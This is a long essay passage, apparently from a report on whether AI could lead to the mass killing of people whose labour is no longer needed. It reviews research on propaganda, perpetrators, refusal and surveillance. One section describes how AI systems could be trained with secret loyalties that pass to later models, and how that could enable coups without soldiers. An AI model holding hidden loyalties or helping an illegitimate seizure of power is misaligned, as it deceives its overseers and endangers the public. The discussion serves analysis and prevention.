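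Dehumanization may also come after the violence. The sociologist Aliza Luft, drawing on testimony from Rwandan perpetrators, argues that some were distressed when they first killed but came to see their victims as less than human as they kept killing.

### Harm for gain and harm as punishment

The clearest experimental evidence comes from Rai, Valdesolo and Graham (2017), in *Dehumanization increases instrumental violence, but not moral violence*. They distinguish harming people for gain from harming people who seem to deserve it. They propose that dehumanization should make the first kind easier by dulling sympathy, but not the second, because punishment makes sense only if the victim can understand it and suffer from it.

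They measured how human a victim seemed by asking Americans, recruited online, whether the victim could make plans, feel pain, love and hate. In two surveys, they compared the answers with approval of various harmful practices. In an experiment, they asked people how willing they would be, on a scale from 1 to 7, to break a stranger's thumb. Some people read that they would get $2 million for doing it, and others read that the stranger recruited poor young women into prostitution. The stranger was described either only as "a man" or as John, who was 29, ambitious, imaginative and insecure.

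| Study | Harm for gain | Harm as punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Attitudes to existing practices (187 people) | Sweatshops and animal testing: correlation of −0.39 between perceived humanity and approval | Executing murderers and killing enemy soldiers: −0.01 |
| Attitudes to drone strikes (101 people) | Strikes that kill civilians: −0.34 | Strikes that kill terrorists: 0.11, statistically no different from zero |
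| Breaking a stranger's thumb (363 people) | Willingness of 4.64 for "a man", 3.90 for John | 4.04 for "a man", 4.13 for John |

The thumb experiment is the only one of these that tests cause and effect, and it is rather weak. The most important difference, how much more the description mattered when the motive was money, missed the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.086). John, unlike "a man", is also a particular person with a name, so the experiment may have measured sympathy for individuals more than dehumanization.

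Another of the experiments gives better evidence that the effect can also work in reverse, with intended harm leading to dehumanization. People who imagined pricking a stranger's finger with a pin for $10 then rated the stranger's humanness at 3.91 on a five-point scale, compared with 4.46 among people who had not imagined it. Imagining the same harm as a punishment did not lower the rating. People seem to dehumanize others partly to excuse harm they already intend to do.

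Nobody in these studies hurt anyone, and a pinprick is much less serious than a massacre. The distinction is still useful for the AI argument, because a ruler who lets redundant people die to save money is harming them for gain. Rai and colleagues suggest that when Nazis compared Jews to rats, they may mainly have reduced the German public's sympathy rather than increased Nazi officials' hatred. If so, dehumanization would matter most for neglect, because neglect requires only that enough people don't care.

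### How Nazi propaganda described Jewish minds

In *Dehumanization and mass violence*, Landry, Orr and Mere (2022) looked for the same process in a real genocide. They took every passage about Jews from 140 translated pieces of Nazi propaganda published between 1927 and 1945, about 57,000 words. They counted words for experience, such as "hurt" and "enjoy", and words for agency, such as "plan" and "think". They dated the start of the Holocaust to July 1941, when German forces moved from limited shootings to the indiscriminate murder of Jewish civilians.

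Before July 1941, words for experience became steadily rarer in passages about Jews, while they became more common in other passages from the same propaganda. This fits the theory that perpetrators stop seeing their victims as able to suffer. After July 1941, words for agency became more common in the passages about Jews. Landry and colleagues suggest that the propagandists had begun to portray Jews as demons, clever and purposeful but morally subhuman.

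Agency words jumped by almost the same amount in passages that were not about Jews, which weakens the finding about agency. Threat words were also more common after July 1941, but the study compared them only within passages about Jews, so the rise may reflect a war that was going badly. Words about death, health and purity did increase before the killing began.

The data are also thin, since only 58 of the 210 months had enough text to analyse and 81% of the months before the Holocaust were missing. Landry and colleagues call their results suggestive. Even a complete archive of propaganda could not show whether it made anyone more willing to kill.

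### Radio in Rwanda

Rwanda is the case where researchers have come closest to measuring the effect of propaganda on killing. Radio-Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM), a popular station founded by Hutu hardliners, called for the extermination of the Tutsi during the 1994 genocide. Writers have often treated the station as a main cause of the killing and have nicknamed it "radio machete".

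Rwanda is so hilly that one village could receive RTLM, a radio station that called for genocide, while a similar village nearby could not. Yanagizawa-Drott (2014), in *Propaganda and Conflict*, used this as a natural experiment, comparing RTLM reception in each village with the number of people later prosecuted for violence there. Participation was 12–13% higher where reception was one standard deviation better. Reception of another station, which did not call for genocide, had no such effect. Yanagizawa-Drott attributes about 51,000 perpetrators to RTLM, roughly 10% of the total.

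The broadcasts led an estimated 6,000 people to join militias in villages that received them, and indirectly led another 16,000 to join through the influence of neighbouring villages.

Straus was more sceptical in *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects*. In a 2002 survey of 210 convicted perpetrators, 85% of the 176 who answered the question said radio had not led them to take part. Nobody named it as their main reason. Most said a local official, a member of the elite or a group of violent men had recruited them in person. In the surviving transcripts, RTLM was most extreme from mid-May onwards, when most of the victims were already dead.

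These findings conflict less than they seem to, because a man whose neighbour recruited him would truthfully say that radio had not, even if the neighbour had been listening to RTLM. Straus also finds that the minority who said radio incited them committed more violence and were more likely to be leaders, though the most violent men may have been the keenest listeners. The updated version of the study, *What is the Relationship Between Hate Radio and Violence?* (2019), still describes the effects as marginal and conditional.

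The 10% estimate may be too high, however. Danning (2018), in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, tested how well the statistical model predicted participation in villages that were not used to fit it, and found that adding radio reception did not improve the predictions. The sociologist Hollie Nyseth Brehm found no significant association when she analysed larger districts instead of villages. Danning also points out that reception is a poor measure of listening, since people carried radios into the fields and gathered where the signal was good. This objection is weaker by itself, because a noisy measure usually makes an effect harder to detect.

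RTLM often called Tutsis *inyenzi*, or cockroaches, a standard example of dehumanization, but it also presented killing as self-defence. In a content analysis that Yanagizawa-Drott cites, the station's most common inflammatory statements were about atrocities by Tutsi rebels, Tutsi involvement in the war or a conspiracy, and the rebels' desire for power over Hutus.

### Subhuman, enemy or burden?

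In *Seven challenges for the dehumanisation hypothesis*, the psychologist Harriet Over (2019) bases a general objection on this kind of evidence. Nazi writers called Jews parasites and worms, but in the same texts they called them swindlers, traitors and slanderers who wanted to rule the world, accusations that make sense only against humans. Over argues that victims are often in danger because perpetrators credit them with human qualities such as cunning and spite.

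Psychologists who study dehumanization replied that this misrepresented their view. Vaes, Paladino and Haslam (2021), in *Seven Clarifications on the Psychology of Dehumanization*, called it a straw man. Giner-Sorolla, Burgmer and Demir (2020), in *Commentary on Over (2020)*, said that nobody believes perpetrators see their victims as identical to animals. A person can seem human in some ways and less human in others, so a "criminal" might seem to have a mind but no conscience. But they accepted that their field had not properly tested whether recognising a human mind is enough to produce moral concern.

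Over replied in *Falsifying the dehumanisation hypothesis* that her critics disagree about what dehumanization is. One philosopher says that perpetrators see their victims as subhuman creatures, while Vaes and colleagues say that no psychological account involves a categorical denial of humanity. Her complaint is fair, because a theory that counts both "rat" and "criminal mastermind" as dehumanization is hard to prove wrong.

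Later experiments have tried to separate dehumanization from plain dislike. The six studies in *Attribution of undesirable character traits, rather than trait-based dehumanization, predicts punishment decisions* found that people punished others more harshly when they thought them unpleasant, whether or not they also saw them as lacking human traits. *Animalistic slurs increase harm by changing perceptions of social desirability* suggests that animal insults likewise lead to harm by making their targets seem less likable. But two studies in *Dehumanization after all* (Vaes, 2023) controlled for how desirable each trait was and still found that people saw other groups as less human. These findings show that dehumanization exists, but not that it leads to harm.

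Descriptions of a group as a threat are the best-supported sign that it is in danger of deliberate killing. They were prominent in Nazi propaganda and on Rwandan radio, and they fit the finding that threats to a regime predict mass murder better than discrimination does. They would still produce many false alarms, because governments describe enemies as dangerous in every war. Descriptions of a group as subhuman are probably more a sign of what bystanders will tolerate.

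We have the least evidence on whether describing people as a burden makes killing more likely, because these studies did not measure it. Such talk preceded the murder of disabled people in Nazi Germany, but it is also common in welfare debates in countries where no mass killing follows. If people lost their economic value, we would expect such talk to accompany welfare cuts and neglect. Deliberate killing would become more likely if those in power started to describe the same people as dangerous, for instance after protests.

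### Facebook in Myanmar

In 2018, a UN fact-finding mission investigating the Myanmar army's attacks on the Rohingya called Facebook "a useful instrument for those seeking to spread hate" in a country where, for most users, Facebook was the internet. It described the company's response as slow and ineffective, based partly on its own experience. The mission had reported a post four times for targeting a human rights defender who had supposedly helped its investigation. Each time, Facebook replied that the post broke none of its rules.

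After commissioning a review by the consultancy BSR, Facebook accepted in November 2018 that it had not done enough to stop people from using the platform to incite violence. Amnesty International argued in *The Social Atrocity* (2022) that Facebook's algorithms had actively promoted hatred of the Rohingya because hateful content kept people on the site.

A later UN inquiry, the Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar, traced some of the hatred to the army. Its *Anti-Rohingya Hate Speech on Facebook* (2024) describes a covert network of 43 pages linked to the military, some of which appeared to be about celebrities or entertainment. The pages carried more than 10,000 hateful posts in the second half of 2017. Common themes, again mostly claims about threat, were that the Rohingya were terrorists, that they would make Myanmar Muslim, and that their birth rate endangered the Burmese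 race.

Just Security, an online forum on law and security, cites Myanmar as a stark example of how algorithms that reward engagement can fuel atrocities. But none of these inquiries measured how much violence Facebook caused, and the fact-finding mission asked for an independent study of that question. Soldiers under orders did most of the killing in 2017 and did not need Facebook posts to prompt them. The posts probably did more to make the public accept the attacks than to cause them, as Rai and colleagues would expect.

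### Propaganda written by AI

Generative models can write propaganda about as well as people do. In *How Persuasive Is AI-Generated Propaganda?*, Goldstein and colleagues (2024) tested more than 8,000 Americans using real articles from covert foreign campaigns and versions written by GPT-3, a model from 2020. About 24% of people who read neither version agreed with the articles' claims, compared with 47% of those who read the originals and 44% of those who read GPT-3's versions.

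Newer models can also hold conversations. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025), nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with 19 models. The most persuasive models packed their replies with factual claims, and the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. This is worrying because RTLM's most common inflammatory material was reports of enemy atrocities, and a model could invent such reports endlessly and answer each listener's doubts.

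These studies measured opinions on policy, and changing someone's mind about a policy is much easier than getting them to kill a neighbour. In Rwanda, most perpetrators joined after someone came to them in person, often with a group of armed men, and a chatbot can imitate the conversation but not the physical threat.

AI systems can also produce hateful content without anyone planning it. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks on the social network X. The company apologised and blamed a software update that had made Grok echo users' extremist posts.

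Atrocity prevention organisations have begun to discuss these risks. The Sudikoff Interdisciplinary Seminar on Genocide Prevention's *Generative AI, Mass Atrocities, and Atrocity Prevention* (2025) warns that models that can produce persuasive content at scale could incite violence and spread exclusionary ideologies, but adds that they might also improve early warning. The Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *Evolving Technologies and Atrocity Prevention* (2026) warns mainly about incitement against marginalised ethnic or religious communities and governments that use surveillance tools against their opponents.

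Just Security cites Burkina Faso, where researchers found AI-generated avatars posing as Americans and "pan-Africanists" who supported the new military government. The avatars did not call for violence. Just Security adds that fakes make it easier to dismiss true reports, which could help a government deny a massacre. There is still no well-documented case in which AI-made propaganda caused a mass killing.

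### Could people without work become a target group?

Most victims of genocide and mass killing have belonged to an ethnic, religious or political group. These groups have names, and people usually know who belongs to them. The unemployed are different because people move in and out of unemployment.

Governments have sometimes targeted people by economic class. The Soviet government deported about 1.8 million people as kulaks, or supposedly rich peasants, in 1930 and 1931, and many of them died. But it accused kulaks of exploiting others and sabotaging collective farms, not of being useless.

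Nazi Germany persecuted people for not working. In 1938 the police sent about 10,000 people they classed as "work-shy" or "asocial" to concentration camps. The Gestapo's definition covered men who were fit to work but had twice turned down a job without good reason. Germany was short of workers by then, so the regime was punishing people for withholding labour it wanted. AI might create nearly the opposite situation, in which the state no longer needs people's labour.

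A better parallel is the "social cleansing" of Colombian cities, where vigilantes, paramilitaries and some police officers murdered homeless people, drug users, sex workers and petty thieves, whom they called *desechables*, or disposables. Colombia's National Centre for Historical Memory counted 4,928 victims between 1988 and 2013. That is about 190 a year, far too few to count as a mass killing under the Early Warning Project's definition. The killers also presented their victims as criminals, so even here they portrayed them as a threat as well as useless.

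Sympathy for people who aren't working depends a good deal on why they aren't. The sociologist Wim van Oorschot found in a 2006 study that people in almost every European country felt most concern for the elderly, followed by sick and disabled people, then unemployed people, and immigrants last. People seem to ask whether the needy are to blame for their situation, whether they have given anything in return, and whether they are "one of us". Workers who lost their jobs to AI would attract little blame, because everyone would know what had happened. Their children, who might never have worked, would be seen as having given less in return.

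If nearly everyone lost their economic value, it would be hard to treat the unemployed as outsiders, because they would include most of the country. The danger is probably greater if automation first removes the jobs of an immigrant group, an ethnic minority or one poor region. Existing prejudice could then combine with the complaint that these people live at others' expense. A small elite that used machines as its enforcers might also come to treat everyone else as outsiders.

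Some writers on technology do describe people as useless. The historian Yuval Noah Harari predicted in *Homo Deus* (2016) that AI would create a "useless class", not just unemployed but unemployable. He has explained that he means useless to the economic and political system, not morally worthless, and he presents this as a danger. In a 2022 interview, he said that "we just don't need the vast majority of the population" while explaining why many people fear that the future has no place for them. Shortened clips then spread online as supposed proof that global elites wanted to get rid of people.

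The blogger Curtis Yarvin, who has admirers among American technology investors and politicians, came closer to a proposal. In a 2008 essay about cities run for profit, Yarvin asked what the owners should do with residents who could not support themselves. He joked about turning them into biodiesel, then said the real aim was "a humane alternative to genocide". He suggested keeping them in permanent solitary confinement, each with a virtual-reality headset, so that they could live a rich life in an imaginary world. Yarvin rejected killing them, but they would have no power over anything outside the headset and would stay alive only as long as the owners chose to pay for them.

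## Concentrated control and the need for many participants

Yarvin's scheme would work only if control became concentrated among a few owners who did not need human enforcers. Both conditions are also premises of the AI argument. Past mass killings provide evidence on what leaders do when little restrains them, and on whether a shortage of willing helpers has ever stopped them.

### Does power kill?

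In *20th Century Democide*, the American political scientist R. J. Rummel blamed mass killing by governments on concentrated power: "Power kills, absolute Power kills absolutely." He coined the word democide for any intentional killing of unarmed people by a government, including genocide, deliberate famine and deadly forced labour. Rummel counted almost 170 million victims between 1900 and 1987, more than four times the number of people who died in battle. He attributed about 128 million of them to a few totalitarian regimes, chiefly the Soviet Union, Communist China and Nazi Germany. Democracies accounted for about 1% of the total, and nearly all their victims were foreigners, such as the civilians killed in the bombing of German and Japanese cities.

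Rummel argues that free societies have many independent groups with competing interests. Officials belong to several of these groups at once, so they rarely unite behind something as extreme as mass murder, and anyone planning it would have to worry about leaks.

Rummel's totals are probably much too high. Harff found that he almost always chose figures close to the highest guesses. In *Tito's Slaughterhouse*, Dulić (2004) found that his figures for Yugoslavia relied largely on hearsay and very biased writers. Rummel later raised his total to 262 million, after adding colonial deaths and deciding that China had intended the famine of 1959–61.

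Dulić also criticised Rummel's method of collecting thousands of estimates and using mid-range figures, which assumed that errors in each direction would roughly cancel out. But an estimate can be too high by any amount, and too low only by as much as the true figure. If 100,000 people died and published estimates run from 80,000 to a million, the midpoint is 540,000. Rummel's figure for the Soviet labour camps is almost 40 million deaths. The Soviet records that historians studied after 1991 show fewer than two million deaths in camps and labour colonies under Stalin. Those records are incomplete, but missing files could hardly explain a gap that large.

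Even if the true totals were much lower, dictatorships would still have killed far more of their own citizens than democracies have. But most dictatorships do not commit mass murder. Harff points out that Saudi Arabia is among the most authoritarian states, yet its executions number only in the hundreds. Sri Lanka, by contrast, was a democracy in 1989–90 when its government sent out squads that killed between 13,000 and 30,000 people while suppressing a rebellion.

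Harff concludes that a regime's power is a "permissive condition" for mass violence, not its root cause. This fits the weak statistical effect of autocracy in the study by Esteban and colleagues. If she is right, concentrated control over AI would not establish that those who hold it have a motive for mass violence.

### A small group of leaders

Valentino, who sees mass killing as a strategy, argues that even in dictatorships the decision to kill usually comes from a small group of political or military leaders. He studied eight cases, from Stalin's Soviet Union to Guatemala, and found that these leaders often went ahead without the active support of the wider society, and that neighbours rarely attacked each other of their own accord. He therefore thinks prevention should focus on disarming these leaders and removing them from power. Gregory Stanton, who disputed much of Valentino's book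 in The Wilson Quarterly, called this conclusion extremely useful.

Valentino finds that a few leaders could kill on a huge scale while most people stood by. This counts against the AI argument that rulers have had to keep large numbers of people on their side, because it suggests that rulers' need for public cooperation never protected people much. But leaders still needed some people to do the killing, and those people could have refused.

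### The policemen at Józefów

The best evidence on how such people behave comes from Reserve Police Battalion 101, a German unit of about 500 men that served in occupied Poland. In the 1960s and early 1970s, West German investigators interrogated 210 former members. *One Day in Jozefow* (Browning, 1991) uses these records to reconstruct the battalion's first massacre. Most of the men were dockers, lorry drivers, salesmen and clerks from Hamburg. Their average age was 39, and the army considered most of them too old for the front.

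Early on 13 July 1942, their commander, Major Wilhelm Trapp, told them with tears in his eyes that they had orders to round up the Jews of Józefów, a Polish village, send the young men to a work camp, and shoot everyone else. Then he offered to excuse any of the older men who did not feel up to it. One man stepped forward. When an officer began to berate him, Trapp told the officer to be quiet, and ten or twelve more men came forward.

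Others dropped out during the day. Some asked a sergeant for different work, some lingered by the trucks trying to look busy, and some deliberately missed. One fired past his victim on his fourth round, ran into the forest and vomited. By dusk, the rest had shot about 1,500 women, children and old people. Browning (2024), in a reprinted chapter of his book *Ordinary Men*, estimates that perhaps 10% of the battalion, and certainly no more than 20%, did not become killers.

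The men who refused suffered very little for it. One got extra guard duty and no promotion. A lieutenant refused the day before the massacre, then asked for a transfer home, and the police in Hamburg later promoted him. Browning adds that in hundreds of post-war trials, no defendant or lawyer documented a single case of severe punishment for refusing to kill unarmed civilians.

But their refusal saved no one at Józefów. As Browning says, Trapp's offer "did not matter", because the battalion killed everyone it had orders to kill. For later shootings, officers picked men they knew to be willing. They left most of the brutal work of clearing ghettos to auxiliaries, mainly Ukrainians, Lithuanians and Latvians whom the SS had recruited from prisoner-of-war camps.

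By November 1943 the battalion had taken part in shooting more than 38,000 Jews and deporting 45,000 others, about 166 victims for each man in the unit, according to the Jewish Virtual Library's *Nazi Perpetrators*. Most of the 38,000 died in the massacre of Jewish workers in the Lublin district that November, when the battalion mainly stood guard while the Security Police did the shooting. After the war, Poland tried four members and executed one of them, Trapp. A Hamburg court tried 14 more starting in 1967 but sent only five to prison, and appeal courts later shortened their terms.

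### Why they did it

Browning and the political scientist Daniel Goldhagen studied the same interrogations and reached different conclusions. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Why Did 'Ordinary' Germans Kill Jews?*, Goldhagen argued in *Hitler's Willing Executioners* (1996) that the policemen killed because they, like most Germans, thought it was right to exterminate Jews. The Holocaust Chronicle notes that to support this claim, Goldhagen had to show that antisemitic belief was the central cause of the Holocaust and that ordinary Germans in general would have killed if the regime had asked them to.

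Browning puts more weight on conformity. The men did not want to look weak to their comrades, and refusing meant leaving the horrible work to the others. He compares the men with the volunteers in Stanley Milgram's experiments, where a scientist told each volunteer to give another person what seemed to be increasingly painful electric shocks.

| What the volunteer experienced | Share who obeyed to the end |
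|---|---|
| Heard the victim | About two-thirds |
| Heard and saw the victim | 40% |
| Had to force the victim's hand onto the plate | 30% |
| Did a supporting task while someone else gave the shocks | Nearly all |
| Saw fellow participants refuse | About 10% |

The volunteers had been assured that the shocks did no lasting harm, and some suspected they were fake, so we cannot infer from these percentages how many people would commit murder. But the policemen behaved in a similar way. Many could not bear to shoot people at close range, yet they later helped put tens of thousands on trains to Treblinka and felt they had hardly taken part.

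The interrogations cannot settle the dispute about motives, because the investigators barely asked about antisemitism and the men did not bring it up. The auxiliaries weaken Goldhagen's argument, since they took part in the same killing without having grown up in Germany, though many had volunteered to escape starvation in the camps. On either view, the Nazi leadership easily found enough killers, even among middle-aged reservists, who seemed unlikely candidates.

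Two of the men who refused explained that they did not need to worry about the effect on their police careers. One was a craftsman with his own workshop, and the other, the lieutenant who was transferred home, owned a timber business. If AI destroyed most other jobs, the remaining soldiers and police officers would have much more to lose by refusing an order.

### How many Rwandans took part

Rwanda's genocide involved a far larger share of the population. Straus (2004) explains in *How many perpetrators were there in the Rwandan genocide?* that earlier estimates of the number of perpetrators ranged from tens of thousands to three million. The highest figure would make almost every Hutu adult a perpetrator. Straus himself estimates that there were 175,000 to 210,000, or about one in six or seven adult Hutu men.

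*Analyzing Participation in the 1994 Genocide in Rwanda* uses the verdicts of the community courts that tried most suspects. It estimates that 847,000 to 888,000 people took part, but most of them only looted or destroyed property. About 230,000 committed violent crimes. These courts had few trained judges and certainly made mistakes, but it is reassuring that Straus reached a similar figure by a different method.

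If 800,000 people died, there were about three and a half victims for each violent perpetrator, compared with 166 for each member of Battalion 101. The number varied widely around this average. Human Rights Watch describes soldiers who fired machine guns into crowds and may have killed dozens or hundreds of people each, while elsewhere a group of men with clubs killed one person.

The economist Thorsten Rogall argues that so many people could die in about 100 days only because so many civilians joined in. He estimates that each additional militiaman who arrived from outside a village led about seven more local civilians to take part. The organisers needed many helpers, but they could recruit them quickly with a small number of armed men.

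### When refusal has stopped a killing

No one has counted how often refusal has prevented a mass killing, and a count would miss the most important cases. Leaders who expect their soldiers to disobey may never give the order, which leaves nothing to record. So the massacres we know about come disproportionately from cases where enough people obeyed.

Research on protest movements provides some indirect evidence. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that aimed to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or secede. About 53% of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones. Nonviolent campaigns did better partly because they attracted more people, which made soldiers and police more likely to have friends or relatives in the crowd and to change sides. In the Philippines in 1986, for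 example, troops refused to attack crowds protecting mutinous officers, and President Ferdinand Marcos fled.

Defections may be partly a result of success, because soldiers also desert regimes that look likely to fall. Chenoweth and Stephan also measured whether campaigns achieved their aims, not whether a massacre took place. Evan Perkoski and Chenoweth later studied mass killing directly and found that nonviolent uprisings were almost three times less likely than violent ones to end in it, and that campaigns which won over part of the army were among the safest.

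Individual refusals have usually achieved much less. In Beijing in 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Tiananmen Square. The government replaced and later imprisoned him, and the army, including his own troops, shot its way into the city. In Rwanda, the prefect of Butare, Jean-Baptiste Habyalimana, kept large-scale killing out of most of his prefecture for nearly two weeks. The government then dismissed him, and the massacres began within days.

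Refusal worked better when a whole organisation supported it. Italian commanders in occupied parts of France, Greece and Yugoslavia refused to hand Jews over to the Germans, which protected thousands of people until Italy surrendered in September 1943. The Germans could not replace an allied army as easily as the Rwandan government could replace a prefect.

Much the same happened with useful workers, whose value protected them only if replacements were scarce. The AI argument is right that refusal can matter, but it exaggerates how often individuals acting on conscience have stopped a determined government. Rulers have more to fear from mass disobedience, and machines that could replace a whole army would remove that fear.

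### What machines change

Killing itself has sometimes taken very few people. At Treblinka, about 30 German staff and about 100 auxiliary guards murdered roughly 900,000 people and forced Jewish prisoners to do most of the physical work. Nuclear weapons would let a small group kill even more, though they would also destroy much of what the killers wanted to keep. For the Nazis, finding people, driving them out of their homes and transporting them was harder than killing them, and Browning points out that this is where the manpower went.

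| Task | People who did it in past killings | What machines can do now | What still takes people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying | Clerks, informers, neighbours | Search cameras, phones and records | Choosing whom to look for |
| Deciding | Leaders and officers | Suggest and rank targets | Approval, which may be very brief |
| Guarding | Police cordons, camp guards | Watch fences and track movement | Arresting, moving and holding people |
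| Killing | Firing squads, militias, camp staff | Guide bombs, and let some drones find and attack targets | Supplying, repairing and usually launching the weapons |
| Administering | Officials, railway staff | Draft orders, keep records, plan transport | Supervision and physical supply |

**Identifying people** is the task that governments have automated furthest. Just Security describes how police in Xinjiang, in north-western China, combine facial recognition, phone data and other records to monitor the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. According to documents that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019, the system flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious in one week of June 2017. The authorities sent 15,683 of them to what they called education and training, and detained 706 as criminal suspects.

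The Chinese government says that the centres taught job skills and prevented terrorism, that all the trainees had graduated by the end of 2019, and that the leaked documents are fabrications. The UN human rights office concluded in 2022 that China's treatment of the Uyghurs may amount to crimes against humanity. Critics have documented mass detention, forced labour and forced sterilisation, but not mass killing.

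Automation did not reduce the number of people the state needed in Xinjiang. The researchers Adrian Zenz and James Leibold counted about 100,000 advertisements for security jobs there in the year to July 2017. A computer that flags 24,000 people in a week creates a lot of work for police and guards. At this stage, machines let a state repress more people, but it still needs thousands of officers to do it.

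**Deciding whom to kill** is harder to judge from outside. Israeli intelligence officers told journalists that after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, the army used a system called Lavender to mark Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. The Lemkin Institute, an advocacy group that considers Israel's campaign genocidal, summarises the critics' case in its *Statement on Artificial Intelligence, War, and the New Dystopia* (2026). The statement says that Lavender marked 37,000 people with an error rate of 10%, that officers sometimes approved a target in 20 seconds after checking only that the target was a man, and that the army accepted dozens of civilian deaths in a single strike.

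The Israeli army denies using an AI system to identify militants. It describes Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence, not a list of people it may attack. It says analysts must examine each target independently and commanders must weigh the expected harm to civilians.

If the critics' figures are right, about 3,700 people were on the list by mistake. At 20 seconds each, one officer could approve all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks. A human still makes each decision in such a system, but far fewer people have a chance to object. The role of those who remain also resembles the supporting task in Milgram's experiments, which nearly everyone carried out.

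A killing with fewer participants also has fewer witnesses. The protests that made Hitler halt the official murder of disabled people began only after news of it had spread. A killing carried out mostly by machines would be easier to hide, at least until people noticed the victims were missing.

Guarding and killing remain mostly human work. Drones can already attack some targets without an operator, but armies need people to transport, load and repair them. Emptying a city of people hiding in cellars is much harder for a machine than hitting a vehicle in a field. The populectomy essay describes hypothetical killers who need no helpers, which would require robots far more capable than any army has today.

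### Coups without soldiers

A leader who wanted to kill without human helpers would first need to control the machines. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how a small group could use AI to seize power, even in an established democracy. Coups usually need soldiers and officials to cooperate. The Soviet coup of August 1991 collapsed within three days, partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament.

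Davidson and colleagues argue that AI could remove the need for many participants in several ways. A head of state could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems that obey only the head of state. This might look like ordinary modernisation until someone gave an illegal order. Someone could also train AI systems to have secret loyalties, so that they serve a particular person while appearing to serve everyone. If those systems helped to build the next generation, they could pass the loyalty on, and it might eventually reach systems that an army had bought in good faith.

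The third possibility is that a few people get exclusive access to the most capable systems. The head of an AI company might have the equivalent of a huge staff of expert strategists, hackers and weapons designers before anyone else had anything comparable. A coup would not require control of the whole army. Some past coups succeeded with only a few battalions because the plotters persuaded or forced other units to stay out of the way.

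*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) also treats a takeover by whoever controls the most advanced AI as a major risk, separate from the risk of a takeover by AI systems themselves. It suggests spreading data centres and the production of advanced chips across several democracies, so that no single group could control them.

The argument about secret loyalties is the most speculative because it requires every inspection to miss them. The argument about replacing soldiers is more convincing because it requires only a change in who obeys whom, though it does not apply to any country yet.

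A coup also need not lead to a massacre. Most coups kill few people, and someone who had seized power with an invincible machine army would have little to fear from the population. But Harff notes that new leaders often suppress their opponents violently after an abrupt change of power. As in the formal model, the danger might be greatest if a coup only partly succeeded and some people could still fight back.

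### Could AI systems refuse?

AI developers could train their systems to refuse, as some soldiers do. Anthropic intends its Claude models to do this. Its constitution for Claude, a January 2026 document describing how Claude should behave, says that seizures of power have needed many people's cooperation and that replacing those people with AI could remove an important check. It compares Claude with a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters, and tells it not to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. To judge legitimacy, Claude should consider whether the process is fair, whether courts, elections and the press can hold the people involved to account, and whether those people are acting openly.

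OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, is less specific about coups. Its 2025 version rules out using OpenAI's models for genocide, persecution or mass surveillance, or to undermine people's participation in civic life.

An AI refusal could be more effective than a human one. Suppose a ruler orders 1,000 guards to shoot and each has a 15% chance of refusing. About 150 refuse, but the other 850 shoot and the victims still die, much as they did at Józefów. If one AI model controlled all 1,000 weapons and had a 15% chance of refusing, there would be a 15% chance that nobody fired.

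A ruler can test in private whether a model will obey before relying on it. If it refuses, engineers can retrain it until it complies, or the ruler can choose another. Generals cannot test soldiers this way, and uncertainty about whether soldiers would obey has probably prevented some orders. A ruler who knew the model would obey would have one less reason to hesitate.

Anthropic can change the rules it writes for Claude. Its constitution covers its general-access models, but says that some specialised models do not fully fit it. It also tells Claude not to resist retraining or shutdown. If Anthropic behaved very badly, Claude could stop helping but should not sabotage or deceive the company. These limits have a good reason, because nobody can yet verify that a model's values are sound, and a model that resisted correction could be dangerous in other ways. But they also mean that whoever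 controls Claude's training can remove its refusal.

Other people could remove the rules. Anyone who stole a model or downloaded a published one could train it not to refuse. A government could pressure a developer, buy from a competitor or build its own.

### The position in late 2026

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is an early test of whether a supplier can set limits on a government. Anthropic asked for assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk. The Lemkin Institute calls this a final warning about automated atrocities.

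The government argued that a company that can influence its models after selling them is a security risk. On 25 September 2026, a federal appeals court accepted that argument and upheld the designation by two votes to one. In August, a California court had ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. The Next Web reported in October that Anthropic had asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

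The government's argument has some merit, since an army can hardly depend on weapons that a private company might switch off during a war. But the ability to switch them off is also what would let a developer stop an illegal use. The Pentagon also had alternatives. According to the Lemkin Institute, it replaced Anthropic with OpenAI, which at first accepted a more permissive contract and then, after public criticism, added limits on domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The institute considers those limits weak. One clause, for example, forbids only "intentional" surveillance of Americans, and the full contract is not public.

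One company's refusal therefore had much the same effect as General Xu's in Beijing. It hurt the company, and the state found a replacement. If every capable developer had insisted on the same limits, the Pentagon would have had to accept them or build its own models.

The Pentagon also plans to bring its drone programmes together under an Autonomous Warfare Command. The command would begin operating by 1 October 2027, according to an internal memo of 30 November that DefenseScoop reported in December. In April the Lemkin Institute had warned of a centre where AI would choose targets and send orders to kill directly to robots. The planned command need not work that way and would still employ many people, but it would put more autonomous weapons under fewer commanders.

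International rules for autonomous weapons are some way off. On 21 November, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing them. The Science Diplomat reported that experts have two years to write a text, and that governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed taking five years to reach a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

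The Geneva talks take place under a treaty that covers armed conflict, including civil war, but not policing. The new rules might therefore not apply to a government that used armed robots against unarmed protesters, unless the violence grew into a war.

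## How mass killing is forecast, and how well

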